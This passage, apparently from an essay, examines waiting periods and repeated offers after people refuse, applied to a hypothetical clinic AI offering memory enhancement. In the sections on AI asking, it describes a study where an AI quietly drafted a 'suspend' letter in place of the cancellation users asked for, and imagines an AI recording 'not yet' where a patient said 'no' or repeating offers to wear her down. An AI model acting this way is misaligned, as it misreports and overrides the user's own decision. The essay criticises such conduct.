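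Newer estimates for suicide mostly point the same way but vary in size. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a data archive's summary of work by Arnold and Priestley, reports about 5 percent fewer gun suicides and 2 percent fewer suicides overall, using county records from 1991 to 2019. A preliminary paper by Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, estimates a fall of 12 percent. It also reports a fall of 37 percent among white people, which is puzzling because they account for most firearm suicides in the United States, so the overall fall should be larger. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* gives a reduction of only 2 percent from the fifth year of a law, with a margin of error running from 9 percent fewer suicides to 6 percent more. According to Arnold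 Ventures' *Amid shifting legal and political landscapes*, the research organisation RAND rates the evidence on firearm suicide and total homicide as moderate. That rating seems fair for suicide and perhaps generous for homicide.

If waiting periods do prevent suicides, the most likely explanation is that people change their minds. Edwards and colleagues point out that some people attempt suicide within hours of first thinking of it, and that most who survive a nearly fatal attempt eventually die of something else. Neither they nor Hadah and colleagues found a significant rise in suicides by other methods, though Luca and colleagues found signs in some of their models that a few people did switch. Someone can change their mind about suicide and still buy the gun. A man who wants to shoot himself may no longer want to die when the law lets him collect the gun five days later, and may then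 keep it for thirty years.

Arnold and Priestley also found that waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. This suggests that the wait works mainly by keeping a gun out of reach until the impulse passes. If five days of reflection were enough, it should matter less whether the man could buy a gun across the state line the same day.

For buyers with no violent plans, the most useful evidence comes from the half-year of record gun sales that began in late 2012, around the time of Barack Obama's re-election and the Sandy Hook school shooting. Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, found that sales rose less in states that delay handgun purchases. In relative terms, sales in those states were 14 percent lower and homicides 3 percent lower, although Google searches did not suggest that people there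 were less interested in guns. Because even a short delay seemed to put people off, Koenig and Schindler conclude that some buyers act on a wish that soon fades. That is plausible, but some of these states also make buyers apply and pay for a permit, and a person who gives up over the paperwork hasn't necessarily stopped wanting the gun.

### Abortion

Rowlands and Thomas's review, *Mandatory Waiting Periods before Abortion and Sterilization*, describes laws that mostly delayed women. In 1992 Mississippi introduced a 24-hour wait, which in practice meant two visits in person. Afterwards the state's abortion rate fell, more women had abortions in the second trimester, and more residents went to other states for abortions. The rate may have fallen partly because some women changed their minds, but it also fell because others travelled or could not manage a second visit.

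Tennessee introduced a 48-hour wait for abortions in 2015. Rowlands and Thomas cite a 2019 working paper by Lindo and Pineda-Torres, in which the share of abortions in the second trimester rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. The law may have pushed some women past the twelfth or thirteenth week, but the share would also rise if some women who would have had early abortions had none. The figure alone therefore can't distinguish delay from a change of mind or a lost chance to have an abortion.

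A study of Utah's 72-hour rule comes closer to doing so, because Roberts and colleagues asked women how certain they were. Most were certain when they arrived for the compulsory information visit and remained so after both the visit and the wait. The few whose certainty changed had been unsure before the visit. According to Rowlands and Thomas, the researchers concluded that counselling those few would make more sense than making everyone wait. The study is the best evidence that a fixed wait seldom changes a settled decision, though women who had already made an appointment are not typical of everyone facing a difficult choice.

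The waits were also longer than the laws required. According to *The Impact of Politicization on Adolescent Medicine Care*, a 2026 review, women in Utah waited a median of eight days between the first visit and the abortion, and some waited seventeen. In a study of Alabama's 48-hour rule, only three of 25 participants had an abortion within a week of the first visit. Appointments were scarce and clinics were far away. A clinic that required the woman to return after fourteen days to confirm her refusal could easily keep her waiting three weeks.

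Some women lose the chance to have an abortion because they pass the legal limit while they wait. In *Abortion policy implementation in Ireland*, a family doctor calls the country's three-day wait "actually a good thing" but a disaster for a woman who is nearly twelve weeks pregnant. All but one of the doctors in that study wanted the government to abolish the wait or make it optional, though several thought it useful for some patients. Women were similarly divided in an early Tennessee survey, where 70 percent of 332 saw no benefit in the wait. An optional wait would give time to the women who want it without delaying the others.

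Rowlands and Thomas firmly oppose these laws, and not all of their evidence is equally strong. They cite a study in which only 1 percent of women regretted an abortion five years later. This is good evidence against the idea that most women decide rashly, but the study covers only women who went ahead, so it can't show whether those who changed their minds during a wait were glad of it.

### Sterilization and assisted dying

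Sterilization is more like the memory procedure, because it is meant to be permanent and the patient is usually well. The wait ranges from 72 hours in Slovakia to 60 days in Brazil and four months in France. Rowlands and Thomas call these periods arbitrary. They found very little research on the harm such waits do and apparently no survey of patients' views of them.

One Danish study found more regret after shorter waits. The median time between consent and operation was one month among people who regretted sterilization and three months among those who did not. Rowlands and Thomas attributed this to waiting lists, some as long as 25 months, rather than to people having too little time to decide. But a long waiting list could itself reduce regret, because people who change their minds while waiting never have the operation. The study therefore gives some support for a delay before carrying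 out an irreversible decision, though it is only one study and the people who waited longer may have differed in other ways.

Amalraj and Arora (2022) explain in *Ethics of a Mandatory Waiting Period for Female Sterilization* that the American rule is a response to a history of coerced sterilization. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, now requires a signed form at least thirty days before the operation. Some of the women the rule was meant to protect may be denied the operation because they want it straight after giving birth and the thirty days are not up. The rule's purpose also matters at the clinic. The wait gives a woman time to withdraw consent that someone pressured her into giving, but continuing to treat her decision as open after she refuses would give that person more time to pressure her.

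A waiting period for assisted dying can prolong a patient's suffering. *Legislation on Medical Assistance in Dying (MAID)*, which discusses the first regional law in Italy, suggests that a week's reflection could benefit patients who are not close to death, but says that lawmakers must weigh it against extreme suffering. In 2021, Canada removed its ten-day wait for patients whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. A patient near the end may die or become unable to consent within ten days, and a count of completed procedures would not distinguish him from someone who had decided to live. The change is evidence of how Canadian legislators weighed the burden of waiting, but not of how often the wait changed a decision.

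### Grossmann's experiment

Economists have also run experiments on time to think. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022), for example, varied how long people had to choose between courses of action. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, studied how rule-makers respond when they know that someone else will have time to think. The results are therefore about when people impose a wait and what they expect from it.

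Each rule-maker had power over a chooser, who faced 25 boxes on a screen. Each box was worth $20, but one, picked at random, contained a "curveball" that wiped out everything the chooser had earned. Someone who opened ten boxes had a 15 in 25 chance of keeping $200, and someone who opened twenty had a 5 in 25 chance of keeping $400. On average, opening twelve or thirteen boxes paid best.

Grossmann surveyed 2,702 rule-makers from a panel representative of the American population in November 2023. Every rule-maker could cap the number of boxes the chooser might open, and entering 25 meant no restriction. What varied was the timing:

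- With 639 rule-makers, the chooser would decide as soon as he had learned the rules.
- With 717, he would learn the rules and decide a day later.
- With 656, he would decide at once but could revise his choice the next day.
- The remaining 690 could themselves choose whether he decided at once or after a day.

Only four choosers played, one under each arrangement. For each chooser, one rule-maker drawn at random set the rule. The rule-makers knew their rule might not take effect. The chooser's part took two days in every case, so letting him decide at once would not have saved him time.

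On average, rule-makers thought a chooser should open 9.6 boxes, expected him to open 11.4, and set a cap of 17.5. About a third set no cap. Most of the others allowed some choices they considered unwise, so they were more tolerant than a strict hard paternalist would be.

People did not loosen the cap for a chooser who had waited a day to decide. The average cap was 17.4 boxes when he decided at once and 17.7 when he decided a day later, a difference that could easily be chance. Grossmann also tested whether the study was too small to detect an effect. He could rule out a difference of more than about 1.5 boxes, and calculated that the data were roughly twelve times more probable if the extra day had no effect than if it had one. The option of revising the choice the next day made no difference to the cap either.

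Of the rule-makers who could impose a wait, 38.7 percent did so, and they set caps no looser than the others in their group. About a quarter of the group imposed both restrictions, 13.5 percent only the wait, and 39.3 percent only the cap. In total, 78 percent restricted the chooser in some way, compared with 68 percent of those who could only set a cap. Grossmann concludes that people add waiting periods to other restrictions rather than replace those restrictions with them.

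His tentative explanation is that the two rules target different people. A wait might correct the moderate mistakes of ordinary choosers, while a cap stops the few who would open nearly every box. The explanation is tentative because he asked what rule-makers expected of the average chooser, not of the most reckless.

Rule-makers expected choosers to open about one box fewer if they had a day to think. This seemed to hold whether the rule-makers themselves favoured few boxes or many, so they expected waiting to make people more cautious even where they thought caution was a mistake. If people do behave this way, a delay at the clinic would turn more acceptances into refusals than refusals into acceptances, since most people would probably regard a brain operation as the riskier choice. The experiment cannot confirm this, because four choosers are far too few to show how waiting affects behaviour.

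Grossmann warns that his result may not extend to emotional decisions such as buying a gun or having an abortion, and that adding a second rule cost his rule-makers nothing. Clinics are in a similar position on cost, since an AI can mark a refusal as provisional at almost no expense. The experiment gives a regulator no reason to expect that clinics allowed to delay refusals would press patients less in other ways.

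### When the decision is not to act

All of these laws delay something that a person wants to do. A man who wants a gun to kill himself has to wait five days for it, and if the wish to die passes on the third day, the wait has saved his life. The woman who declines the memory procedure may also be acting on a passing mood, but she can still ring the clinic when it lifts. The evidence from guns therefore gives the AI a reason to make her wait after she says yes, because she might otherwise have the operation before she has second thoughts, but very little reason to make her wait after she says no.

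Waiting also tends to favour doing nothing. Grossmann opens his paper with Fontenelle's story about the philosopher Leibniz, who thought of marrying when he was fifty. His intended wanted to think it over, and during the delay Leibniz had second thoughts and stayed single. A gun buyer who forgets to return ends up without a gun. But if a clinic cancels an appointment only after a second refusal, a patient who forgets to refuse again still has the appointment. A law that makes people cautious about acting may therefore not have the same effect when inaction is what needs confirming.

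The evidence against waiting periods also has limits here. Most of the harm that Rowlands and Thomas describe comes from second journeys, lost wages and advancing pregnancies. A delay that ends by itself, while the woman stays at home with her memory unchanged, would cause none of these. The evidence from Utah and Alabama is therefore a fair objection to a compulsory second visit, but not to a provisional mark in a file.

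Research on regret gives another reason to treat the two answers differently. People tend to feel worse about a bad result when it follows from something they did than from something they didn't do. In one experiment that Rowlands and Thomas describe, participants read about savers whose investments had done badly, and attributed more regret to those who had switched funds than to those who had not. So a woman who accepts an enhancement by mistake may feel more regret than one who refuses it by mistake. A defender of delay could reply that regret is a poor measure of loss, since someone who has never had an excellent memory may not know what she is missing. That is true, but it also means that people can seldom use regret to judge whether putting a refusal on hold would have helped.

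A delay can also create doubt. Rowlands and Thomas suggest that a long wait gives people time to imagine regretting their choice, and may lead them to reconsider a settled decision. They infer this from general psychology rather than from a trial of waiting periods, but asking people about regret does seem to affect their choices. In a pilot study by O'Carroll and colleagues, people who were not organ donors were more likely to decide to register if they had first rated how much they might regret not registering. If the AI spent the fortnight asking the woman to imagine herself at seventy, forgetful and regretting her choice, it might change her answer without giving her any new information.

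In practice, people rarely have to wait before a refusal takes effect, and consumer law usually gives them time to reconsider an acceptance instead. In the European Union, a customer has about two weeks to cancel certain purchases, but a customer who turns a salesman down has no waiting period before the refusal takes effect.

Abortion can be seen as a held refusal if we set aside the dispute over the fetus and consider only the woman. She is refusing to continue a pregnancy, and because it goes on while she waits, the delay gives her more of what she has refused. Similarly, a two-week wait during the course of six infusions would mean two more doses. The evidence from Mississippi and Tennessee therefore gives some support for stopping the pump at once, but it doesn't apply to a woman who declined before the first dose.

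The nearest everyday case is a patient who wants to leave hospital against his doctor's advice. Staff usually warn him of the risks, ask him to wait for a doctor, and record his decision. If he is competent, he may normally go, and staff need a specific ground to hold him longer, such as doubt about his capacity. He is ill and could die on the way home, so there is far more reason to keep him for an hour than to keep a healthy woman's refusal open for a fortnight. Yet he ordinarily gets a conversation and perhaps a form to sign, which is much closer to a pause than to a delay.

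## When asking again becomes pressure

When a patient goes home against medical advice, hospital staff do not usually ring him every month to ask whether he has changed his mind. The AI at the clinic could easily do this with the woman who declined. It would accept her refusal today, putting nothing on hold, and then repeat the offer every four weeks. Each message might be polite and take her ten seconds to answer, but enough of them could wear her down without ever giving her a reason to change her mind.

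### What Mill allows an adviser

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that people owe each other help in telling the better from the worse, and he wishes they would point out each other's faults more freely than politeness allows. Advice may be "offered to" a person, "even obtruded on him" (pressed on him unasked), provided that "he himself is the final judge". On this view, the AI does not wrong the woman merely because its second request is unwelcome.

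A person offered an enhancement is hardly the final judge if the AI treats every no as open to revision and her first yes as settled. Mill says that when a person's faults harm only himself, others should not feel called on to make his life uncomfortable. An AI that repeats the offer because it has something new to tell her is giving advice. If it repeats the offer because people eventually tire of refusing, it is relying on discomfort, which Mill's permission to advise doesn't cover. Mill sets no limit on the number of requests, so each one has to be judged by whether it tells her something new.

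In the fifth chapter, Mill argues that people may generally advise others to do anything those others are allowed to do. He has doubts only about an adviser who makes a living by promoting what society considers an evil, such as the keeper of a gambling-house. One argument he reports against such people is that nothing is lost if everyone chooses "wisely or foolishly, on their own prompting", without persuasion from anyone with money at stake. He is firmer about alcohol sellers, and thinks their interest in encouraging drunkenness justifies the state in "imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees".

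A clinic that sells better memory differs from Mill's case because few people regard a better memory as an evil. But if the clinic earns a fee for each acceptance and nothing for a refusal, it has a similar conflict of interest. By analogy, a regulator could limit how often the clinic's AI repeats its offer but leave the woman's sister free to raise the subject every Sunday, because the sister isn't paid if the woman accepts.

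### Organ donors and pension savers

The closest experiment to asking again is about organ donation. The economists Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth first reported it in *Don't Take 'No' For An Answer* (2014) and published a fuller version as *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (2025). Between 2010 and 2016 they recruited 1,043 Massachusetts residents, about half in a Harvard laboratory and half online. They connected their software to the state's donor registry, so anyone who signed up became a registered donor. Every participant held a state driving licence, permit or identity card, which meant the state had already given them a chance to register. Of the 377 who had not taken it, 102 (27.1 percent) registered this time, while six of the 666 existing donors withdrew.

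That is a large effect for one more question. Participants were evidently not clicking at random, or more donors would have withdrawn. But they may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would register, and a wish to please would produce the same pattern as a change of mind, as Kessler and Roth acknowledge. They also had no comparison group of non-donors who weren't asked, so they can't show how many would have registered anyway at their next licence renewal.

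New information probably explains some of the change. In the first wave, Kessler and Roth showed some participants a list of the organs a donor can give. The list raised registration among non-donors by about 12 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise. This result suggests that a second request works better when it gives people new information.

Many of the 377 may have left a box blank rather than explicitly said no. People seem to think this matters. In a separate survey of 803 people, Kessler and Roth asked whether relatives should donate the organs of someone who had not registered. When he had left the box blank, 38 percent said yes, but only 27 percent did when he had chosen "I do not want to register". The AI should make the same distinction. A second message would be reasonable if the woman had never answered the first, but she has clearly refused. She would also be agreeing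 to something permanent, whereas a registered donor can leave the registry.

British pension law goes further than asking. Employers automatically enrol eligible staff in a workplace pension, and staff may opt out. According to The Pensions Regulator's *What is re-enrolment?*, every three years employers must put back those who have left or reduced their contributions, if they still qualify. These workers can opt out again. According to the pension provider NOW: Pensions, they get their contributions back if they do so within a month, but after that the money stays invested until they retire or transfer it.

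A worker who ignores re-enrolment starts paying into a pension. Pensions Expert reported that a director at the regulator called re-enrolment a "fresh opportunity" to save, but ignoring an opportunity normally leaves a person as he was. The clinic would be treating the woman the same way if it booked her in for surgery every three years and cancelled only if she objected.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Who leaves their pension after being automatically enrolled* gives an opt-out rate of 7 percent in the first month and 12 percent when later leavers are included. Both figures concern first enrolment, so they do not show how many people refuse a second time. Staying in also does not show that a worker agrees. *Automatic enrolment qualitative research with newborn employers*, a British interview study of new firms, found that workers who stayed in had typically spent little time considering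 it, while those who opted out had usually thought about it more. The researchers interviewed only 25 workers who had opted out. If the pattern is general, though, re-enrolment reverses some of the most considered decisions in the scheme and relies on inertia to keep those workers enrolled.

There is still a reasonable case for the pension rule. A worker's pay and debts can change a lot in three years, his employer contributes too, and he loses little if he opts out promptly. None of this would justify treating silence as consent to an operation.

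Software companies also ask again. An app may offer "not now" to a user who wants "never", and show the same prompt a week later. Researchers use the term "dark patterns" for designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) cites experiments in which such designs influenced users, but the practices it names are obstruction and sneaking, so it offers little evidence about repetition.

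### What a late yes shows

Suppose the woman's opinion of the procedure never changes, but each time the AI asks, there is a 3 percent chance that she says yes because she is tired, distracted or unusually hopeful. If it asks n times, the chance that she says yes at least once is

1 − 0.97ⁿ.

The chance of at least one yes is 3 percent for a single request, about 31 percent for twelve monthly requests, and 84 percent after five years of monthly requests. It rises even though she is no keener on the procedure at the end than at the beginning, because the AI keeps asking after a no but stops at the first yes. If it also kept asking after a yes, and let a later no cancel it, she would probably be back to refusing within a month, but a no would come too late once the operation had been done.

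The 3 percent figure is invented, and the formula assumes that each answer is independent of the last. In a different group of women, 3 percent might be ready to accept when asked again, while the rest would never agree. The first repeat request would also get a yes from 3 percent, but the next eleven would get none. The clinic would need to check when the women accepted before attributing their acceptances to repetition.

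If the woman says yes after being asked again, there are at least three possible explanations. She may have reconsidered because she has learned something or her life has changed. She may be tired of the messages and want them to stop. Or she may be complying, perhaps because she wants to please the AI or takes its persistence as a sign that it knows best. A count of acceptances doesn't separate these cases, much as a fall in abortions after a waiting period doesn't separate changes of mind from missed appointments.

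Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning women who decline the offer to three groups. One would hear only that the offer stays open, one would get a single reminder after a year, and one would get a reminder every month. If the monthly group accepted more often, the extra requests would be the cause, though not necessarily through fatigue. To test for fatigue, researchers could give half of the monthly group a button that stops the messages without accepting. If fewer women with the button accepted the next offer, some of those without it were probably accepting to stop the messages. To test for compliance, researchers could have a neutral service make the offer and not share the answers with the clinic. They could also ask each woman what had changed, although people are not always good at explaining their own decisions.

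The clinic could also check whether a yes lasts by having the AI book the operation only if the woman says yes again a week later. In the example, a woman whose view had not changed would then need to say yes twice in a row, with a 3 percent chance each time, and her chance of having the operation within the year would fall from 31 percent to about 1 percent. A woman who had really changed her mind, with a 95 percent chance of saying yes each time, would pass both steps about 90 percent of the time. The true figure for the first woman would be higher than 1 percent, since people like to stand by what they have said. Even so, confirming a yes that follows several refusals is a simple safeguard, and it fits Feinberg's view that riskier choices should be more clearly voluntary.

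### When an AI does the asking

A request from an AI may be harder to resist than one from a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI or a human persuader. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and had done about eight hours of paid research. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

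Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. If the clinic's AI asks again, it should therefore keep the message to a line or two, and argue for the procedure only if the woman wants to hear the arguments.

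Much of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. Someone who gives 80 pence and then loses interest in the charity has lost very little, but the woman could have had an operation in October because of an opinion that had mostly faded by the following summer. These were single conversations about politics and charity with paid volunteers, so they don't show how people respond to a twelfth request, or to a request about their own brains.

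Even one gentle question can stop some people from carrying out a decision. Yang asked 360 people to play an investor who had publicly backed a start-up. After the lead investor withdrew $6,000, they all decided to pull out too and told an AI to draft a cancellation letter. When the AI simply drafted the letter, 88.3 percent sent it. That fell to between 46.8 and 59.6 percent when the AI first reopened the decision, depending on its approach, and to 60.7 percent when it only asked whether they would like to hear its view.

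Participants could get the letter immediately by repeating the instruction, so some of those who never sent the letter may have reconsidered while others just didn't bother. The task was simulated and the AI's replies were scripted. Yang found that 43.3 percent of the people whose AI complied at once ended up preferring to suspend the investment rather than cancel it, so without that comparison group, the questioning would have seemed to change far more minds than it did.

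In another version, the AI drafted a letter that only suspended the investment, without saying it had changed anything. Of 60 participants, 45 sent it, including 11 who said afterwards they wanted to cancel. They rated this AI as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that complied. The clinic's AI could similarly write "not yet" in the woman's file when she had said "no", and every later request would then look like a reminder she had asked for.

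Chatbots differ widely in how long they keep repeating a suggestion after a user declines it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 conversations. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped at the first. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show whether real people give in when a chatbot keeps asking.

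A life may be at stake in those conversations, which makes persistence far easier to defend than at the clinic. Nepal and colleagues think it is hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but they don't think repetition is enough. Only 2 percent of the replies that urged users to get help asked what was stopping them. Asking that would often be more useful than repeating the offer at the clinic too. If the woman is declining because she can't take a week off work, the AI might be able to offer her another date. She doesn't have to answer, and if she says she just doesn't want the procedure, the AI has no obstacle to remove.

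Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that conversational AI often does harm through a pattern of exchanges, each of which seems warm and appropriate alone. Twelve friendly monthly offers could form such a pattern. A clinic that reviewed its AI's messages one at a time might find nothing wrong, so it should also look at how many each patient has received and how she answered.

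### Four rules for asking again

The simplest rule is never to ask again. The AI tells the woman that the offer stays open and then leaves her alone. Repeated asking then can't wear her down, and the rule suits a strict reader of Mill who worries about paid advisers. But it disadvantages women who would gladly accept if the subject came up but never think of it. The organ donation results suggest that there could be quite a few of them, though probably fewer among people who have clearly refused. A woman could also keep declining because of a risk that surgeons eliminated years ago.

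The AI can avoid that problem by asking again only when the facts change. If the woman declined because she dreaded surgery and the clinic now offers tablets, she has something new to consider. But a clinic can always produce a new fact, such as a discount or a slightly improved version, so the change should bear on the reason she gave, if she gave one, or on something important like the risks or the permanence of the effect. The AI should also be just as ready to send her bad news, because writing when the headache rate falls but not when it rises would be selling the procedure.

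Under the third rule, the woman chooses the interval. When she declines, the AI asks whether she would like to hear from it again and, if so, when. If she ignores the question, it should take that as a no, because otherwise she would get reminders she hadn't asked for. This rule respects her wishes better than the others, but repeated requests still raise the chance of an accidental yes. Even if she hasn't changed her mind, that chance is 31 percent over twelve requests, whether they are monthly or yearly. But her life has more time to change over twelve years than over one, so a yes to a yearly request is more likely to be a real change of mind.

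The last rule leaves the timing to the AI. A well-informed AI could make the offer when it would be most useful to her, such as when she starts training as an interpreter. But the same knowledge would let it ask when she is weakest, such as the evening after she has forgotten her mother's birthday. If good timing raised the chance of a yes to each request from 3 to 10 percent, the chance that she would agree at least once in twelve requests would be 72 percent. Neither she nor a regulator could easily tell whether the AI had chosen the moment for her benefit or the clinic's. That seems too much discretion to give an adviser whose owner profits from a yes.

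When the woman has clearly refused a permanent procedure, the AI should first follow her own choice about how long to wait before asking again. If she expresses no preference, it should contact her only about an important change in the facts. It should be more persistent about urgent treatment for a serious illness.

### Asking to be asked, and forbidding it

Suppose the woman says, "Not now, but ask me again when I turn fifty." The AI's message on her fiftieth birthday is then hardly paternalistic, because paternalism, as Dworkin defines it, requires a lack of consent. But she hasn't consented to a sales pitch, or to another message at fifty-one.

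Her consent should also be her own idea, or at least a deliberate choice. The Pensions Regulator's *Automatic re-enrolment* notes that some employers re-enrol staff more often than the law requires, and often obtain consent through the employment contract. Consent to monthly offers through a line in the clinic's terms and conditions would be similar, and much weaker evidence that she wants them than a deliberate choice.

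Some people ask an AI to persist because they know their own habits. The woman might say, "I turn down everything new, so ask me three times, even if I get irritated." Yang describes a programmer who told an AI assistant not to write complete code for him because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for some, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. The woman might be just as grateful for a third request. But if she tells the AI to drop the subject after the second, it should follow the newer instruction. She can always come back, so little is lost if her irritation was temporary. Otherwise, the AI would have to decide which of her two instructions expresses what she really wants.

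Suppose she says, "Never ask me about this again." Read literally, Mill's remark that advice may be obtruded on a person would let the AI ignore her request. But a tiresome friend is easier to avoid than an AI that keeps her medical records and runs the clinic she depends on. Asking again would also overrule her decision about the conversation for the sake of a benefit she can have whenever she wants. The AI should comply, but it must still tell her if a scan taken for the procedure shows a tumour, since that is news about her health and not a repeat of the offer.

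This rule is hardest to apply when the offer is about to end permanently. Suppose that two years later the clinic decides to stop offering the procedure. She might want to know, or this might be the kind of message she meant to prevent. The AI can avoid the problem by asking, when she first forbids further requests, whether she would want to hear if the offer were about to end. If it did not ask, it cannot know whether she meant to rule out such a notice, so sending one short notice with no recommendation is defensible, but sending a second is not.

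She can lift the ban on asking at any time by contacting the clinic. The AI should not write each year to check whether she still wants the ban, because that would be another way of asking.

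## What changes when an AI does the pausing

Mill's officer meets one walker at a bridge he did not build, while the AI at the clinic offers the procedure, judges the woman's answer and records it. The same software may be doing this in thousands of other clinics. A human doctor can also make an offer and record the reply, so some of the difference is a matter of degree. But an AI can correct a mistake faster than any officer, and one software setting can determine how millions of refusals are handled.

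### Time to warn

The AI is already talking to the woman when she refuses, and it can correct a false belief in its next sentence, so an AI can rarely claim that it had no time to warn. It can also make the correction in Japanese, so it doesn't have the language problem of Dworkin's onlooker.

The main exception is a device that acts faster than a person can think. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) write about brain foundation models, which are AI systems that are trained on large collections of brain recordings and could run brain-computer interfaces. They imagine a paralysed person who controls a robotic arm. The system would detect her intention to reach for something, and the brain activity that comes before she is aware of any intention. It could act within milliseconds, so nobody could warn her and wait for a reply.

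In their design, the early signal makes the arm more responsive, but the arm doesn't move until the conscious intention appears. Mill's officer acts when he is short of time, whereas this system holds back. The difference makes sense because the walker will fall if the officer does nothing, while the arm will stay where it is.

Suppose the woman is wearing a headset that reads her brain activity, and when she says no it picks up a pattern that usually accompanies wanting something. An AI might take this as evidence that she doesn't mean it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't discuss refusals of enhancement, but they would have their system put conscious commands ahead of decoded patterns when the two disagree. Her spoken no should outrank the signal in the same way, even if the signal is accurate, since a person can want a better memory and still decide against having one. The signal may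 well be inaccurate, because consumer headsets give only rough estimates of mental states and muscle movements easily disturb their readings.

An AI can also interrupt people with almost no effort or risk to itself. An officer who grabs people risks an argument or a bruise, and he can't hold two walkers at once, so he has to be selective. An AI can question everyone who refuses enhancement, at any hour, so somebody has to limit it deliberately.

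### Making the offer and judging the answer

The officer gains nothing if the man turns back, but at the clinic, the AI that judges the refusal also described the offer. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems influence a decision before anyone makes it, by ranking the options and making some futures look more realistic than others. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big and often irreversible decisions that a person faces as her own. Opting contrasts with "drifting" into a future through inertia or procedure. Ji worries that a person can have plenty of options and seem to be opting while she mostly follows the path that the system has made look sensible.

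If the AI calls the procedure "your recommended plan" and lets the woman accept with one button but makes her fill in a form to decline, a refusal looks like a departure that needs explaining, and the AI then judges the explanation. Ji's argument can also cast doubt on a refusal, because a poor description of the offer might lead her to say no without really deciding to. But the remedy is a better description, which takes a minute. Holding her refusal for a fortnight would leave her answer under the control of the system that described the offer badly.

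Ji also warns against treating deep uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty. Some experiences change what a person knows and values, so she can't fully judge them beforehand. The AI could correctly predict an 87 percent chance that the woman would be satisfied with the procedure without showing that she should want to become the person who is satisfied. Ji supports these claims with examples and philosophy, not measurements. Doctors and brochures frame choices too, but the clinic's AI differs mainly in that it can frame the offer, answer every objection and write up the result with nobody else present.

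The clinic could divide these jobs between two models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a design in which a second "guardian" model reviews every action the main model suggests and blocks any that would breach a duty of loyalty, care or confidentiality to the user. Lawyers call these fiduciary duties, and they bind a doctor or a trustee to act for the person who depends on them. At the clinic, a guardian could assess whether anything in the conversation justified a check. The duty of confidentiality would also stop the AI from telling the sales department why the woman refused.

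However, the clinic would own both models, and two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that companies may change technical safeguards under financial pressure, so they also want outside reviewers and binding law. A simpler protection would be to send the woman a copy of the record so that she could check whether the AI had written "not yet" where she had said "no".

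### Ten million refusals

A refusal is settled if it is voluntary and the person would keep it on reflection. Suppose 10 million people decline an enhancement and 2 percent of their refusals are not settled. Then 200,000 people have refused by mistake, under pressure or without thinking, and 9.8 million have given their real answer. A routine delay holds up all 10 million refusals.

A check that responds to signs of doubt holds far fewer people. If it catches 80 percent of the unsettled refusals and wrongly flags 5 percent of the settled ones, it holds 160,000 people rightly and 490,000 wrongly, or 650,000 altogether. Only about a quarter of those it holds have an unsettled refusal, because settled refusals are so common that wrongly flagging 5 percent of them holds more people than catching 80 percent of the unsettled ones.

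In general, if u is the share of refusals that are unsettled, s the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of settled refusals that it wrongly flags, the proportion rightly held is

s × u / (s × u + f × (1 − u)).

With the figures above, this is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 0.25. All the figures are invented, so it helps to see what happens when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | Refusals held | Share rightly held |
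|---|---|---|
| No change | 650,000 | 25% |
| Only 0.5% of refusals are unsettled | 537,500 | 7% |
| The check catches every unsettled refusal | 690,000 | 29% |
| The check wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 258,000 | 62% |

Making the check more sensitive barely helps, but it improves a great deal if it mistakenly flags fewer clear refusals. A clinic that wants to hold the right people should therefore work mainly on recognising a clear no.

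What happens to the people it flags matters even more. If the AI holds each of the 490,000 settled refusals for a fortnight, the delays add up to about 18,800 years, though people go on with their lives in the meantime. If it instead asks each person a question that takes one minute, the total is less than a year. A check that is wrong three times out of four is accurate enough to prompt a question but not to justify a delay.

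The check also misses 40,000 people whose refusals are unsettled, which is the strongest argument for delaying everyone. But a delay adds little if the offer stays open, because these people can come back whenever they notice their mistake.

Human officers make different mistakes, so if one misjudges a walker, the next may not. An AI that applies one policy everywhere makes the same mistake everywhere, and its average error rate can hide how often it misjudges a particular group. Suppose a tenth of the 10 million come from a community where people decline politely and indirectly, and the AI takes this for hesitation. If it wrongly flags 32 percent of their settled refusals and 2 percent of everyone else's, the overall rate is still 5 percent, but about 314,000 of the 490,000 people wrongly held belong to that tenth. They could try another clinic, but it may use the same AI.

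In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) describe a similar danger on a larger scale. They argue that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they worry that if a few developers build one set of values into the models everyone uses, those values will spread to every community downstream. They would let each community adapt the systems it uses. That might indirectly help people who decline enhancement, though a community could also adapt an AI to doubt any refusal its elders disliked.

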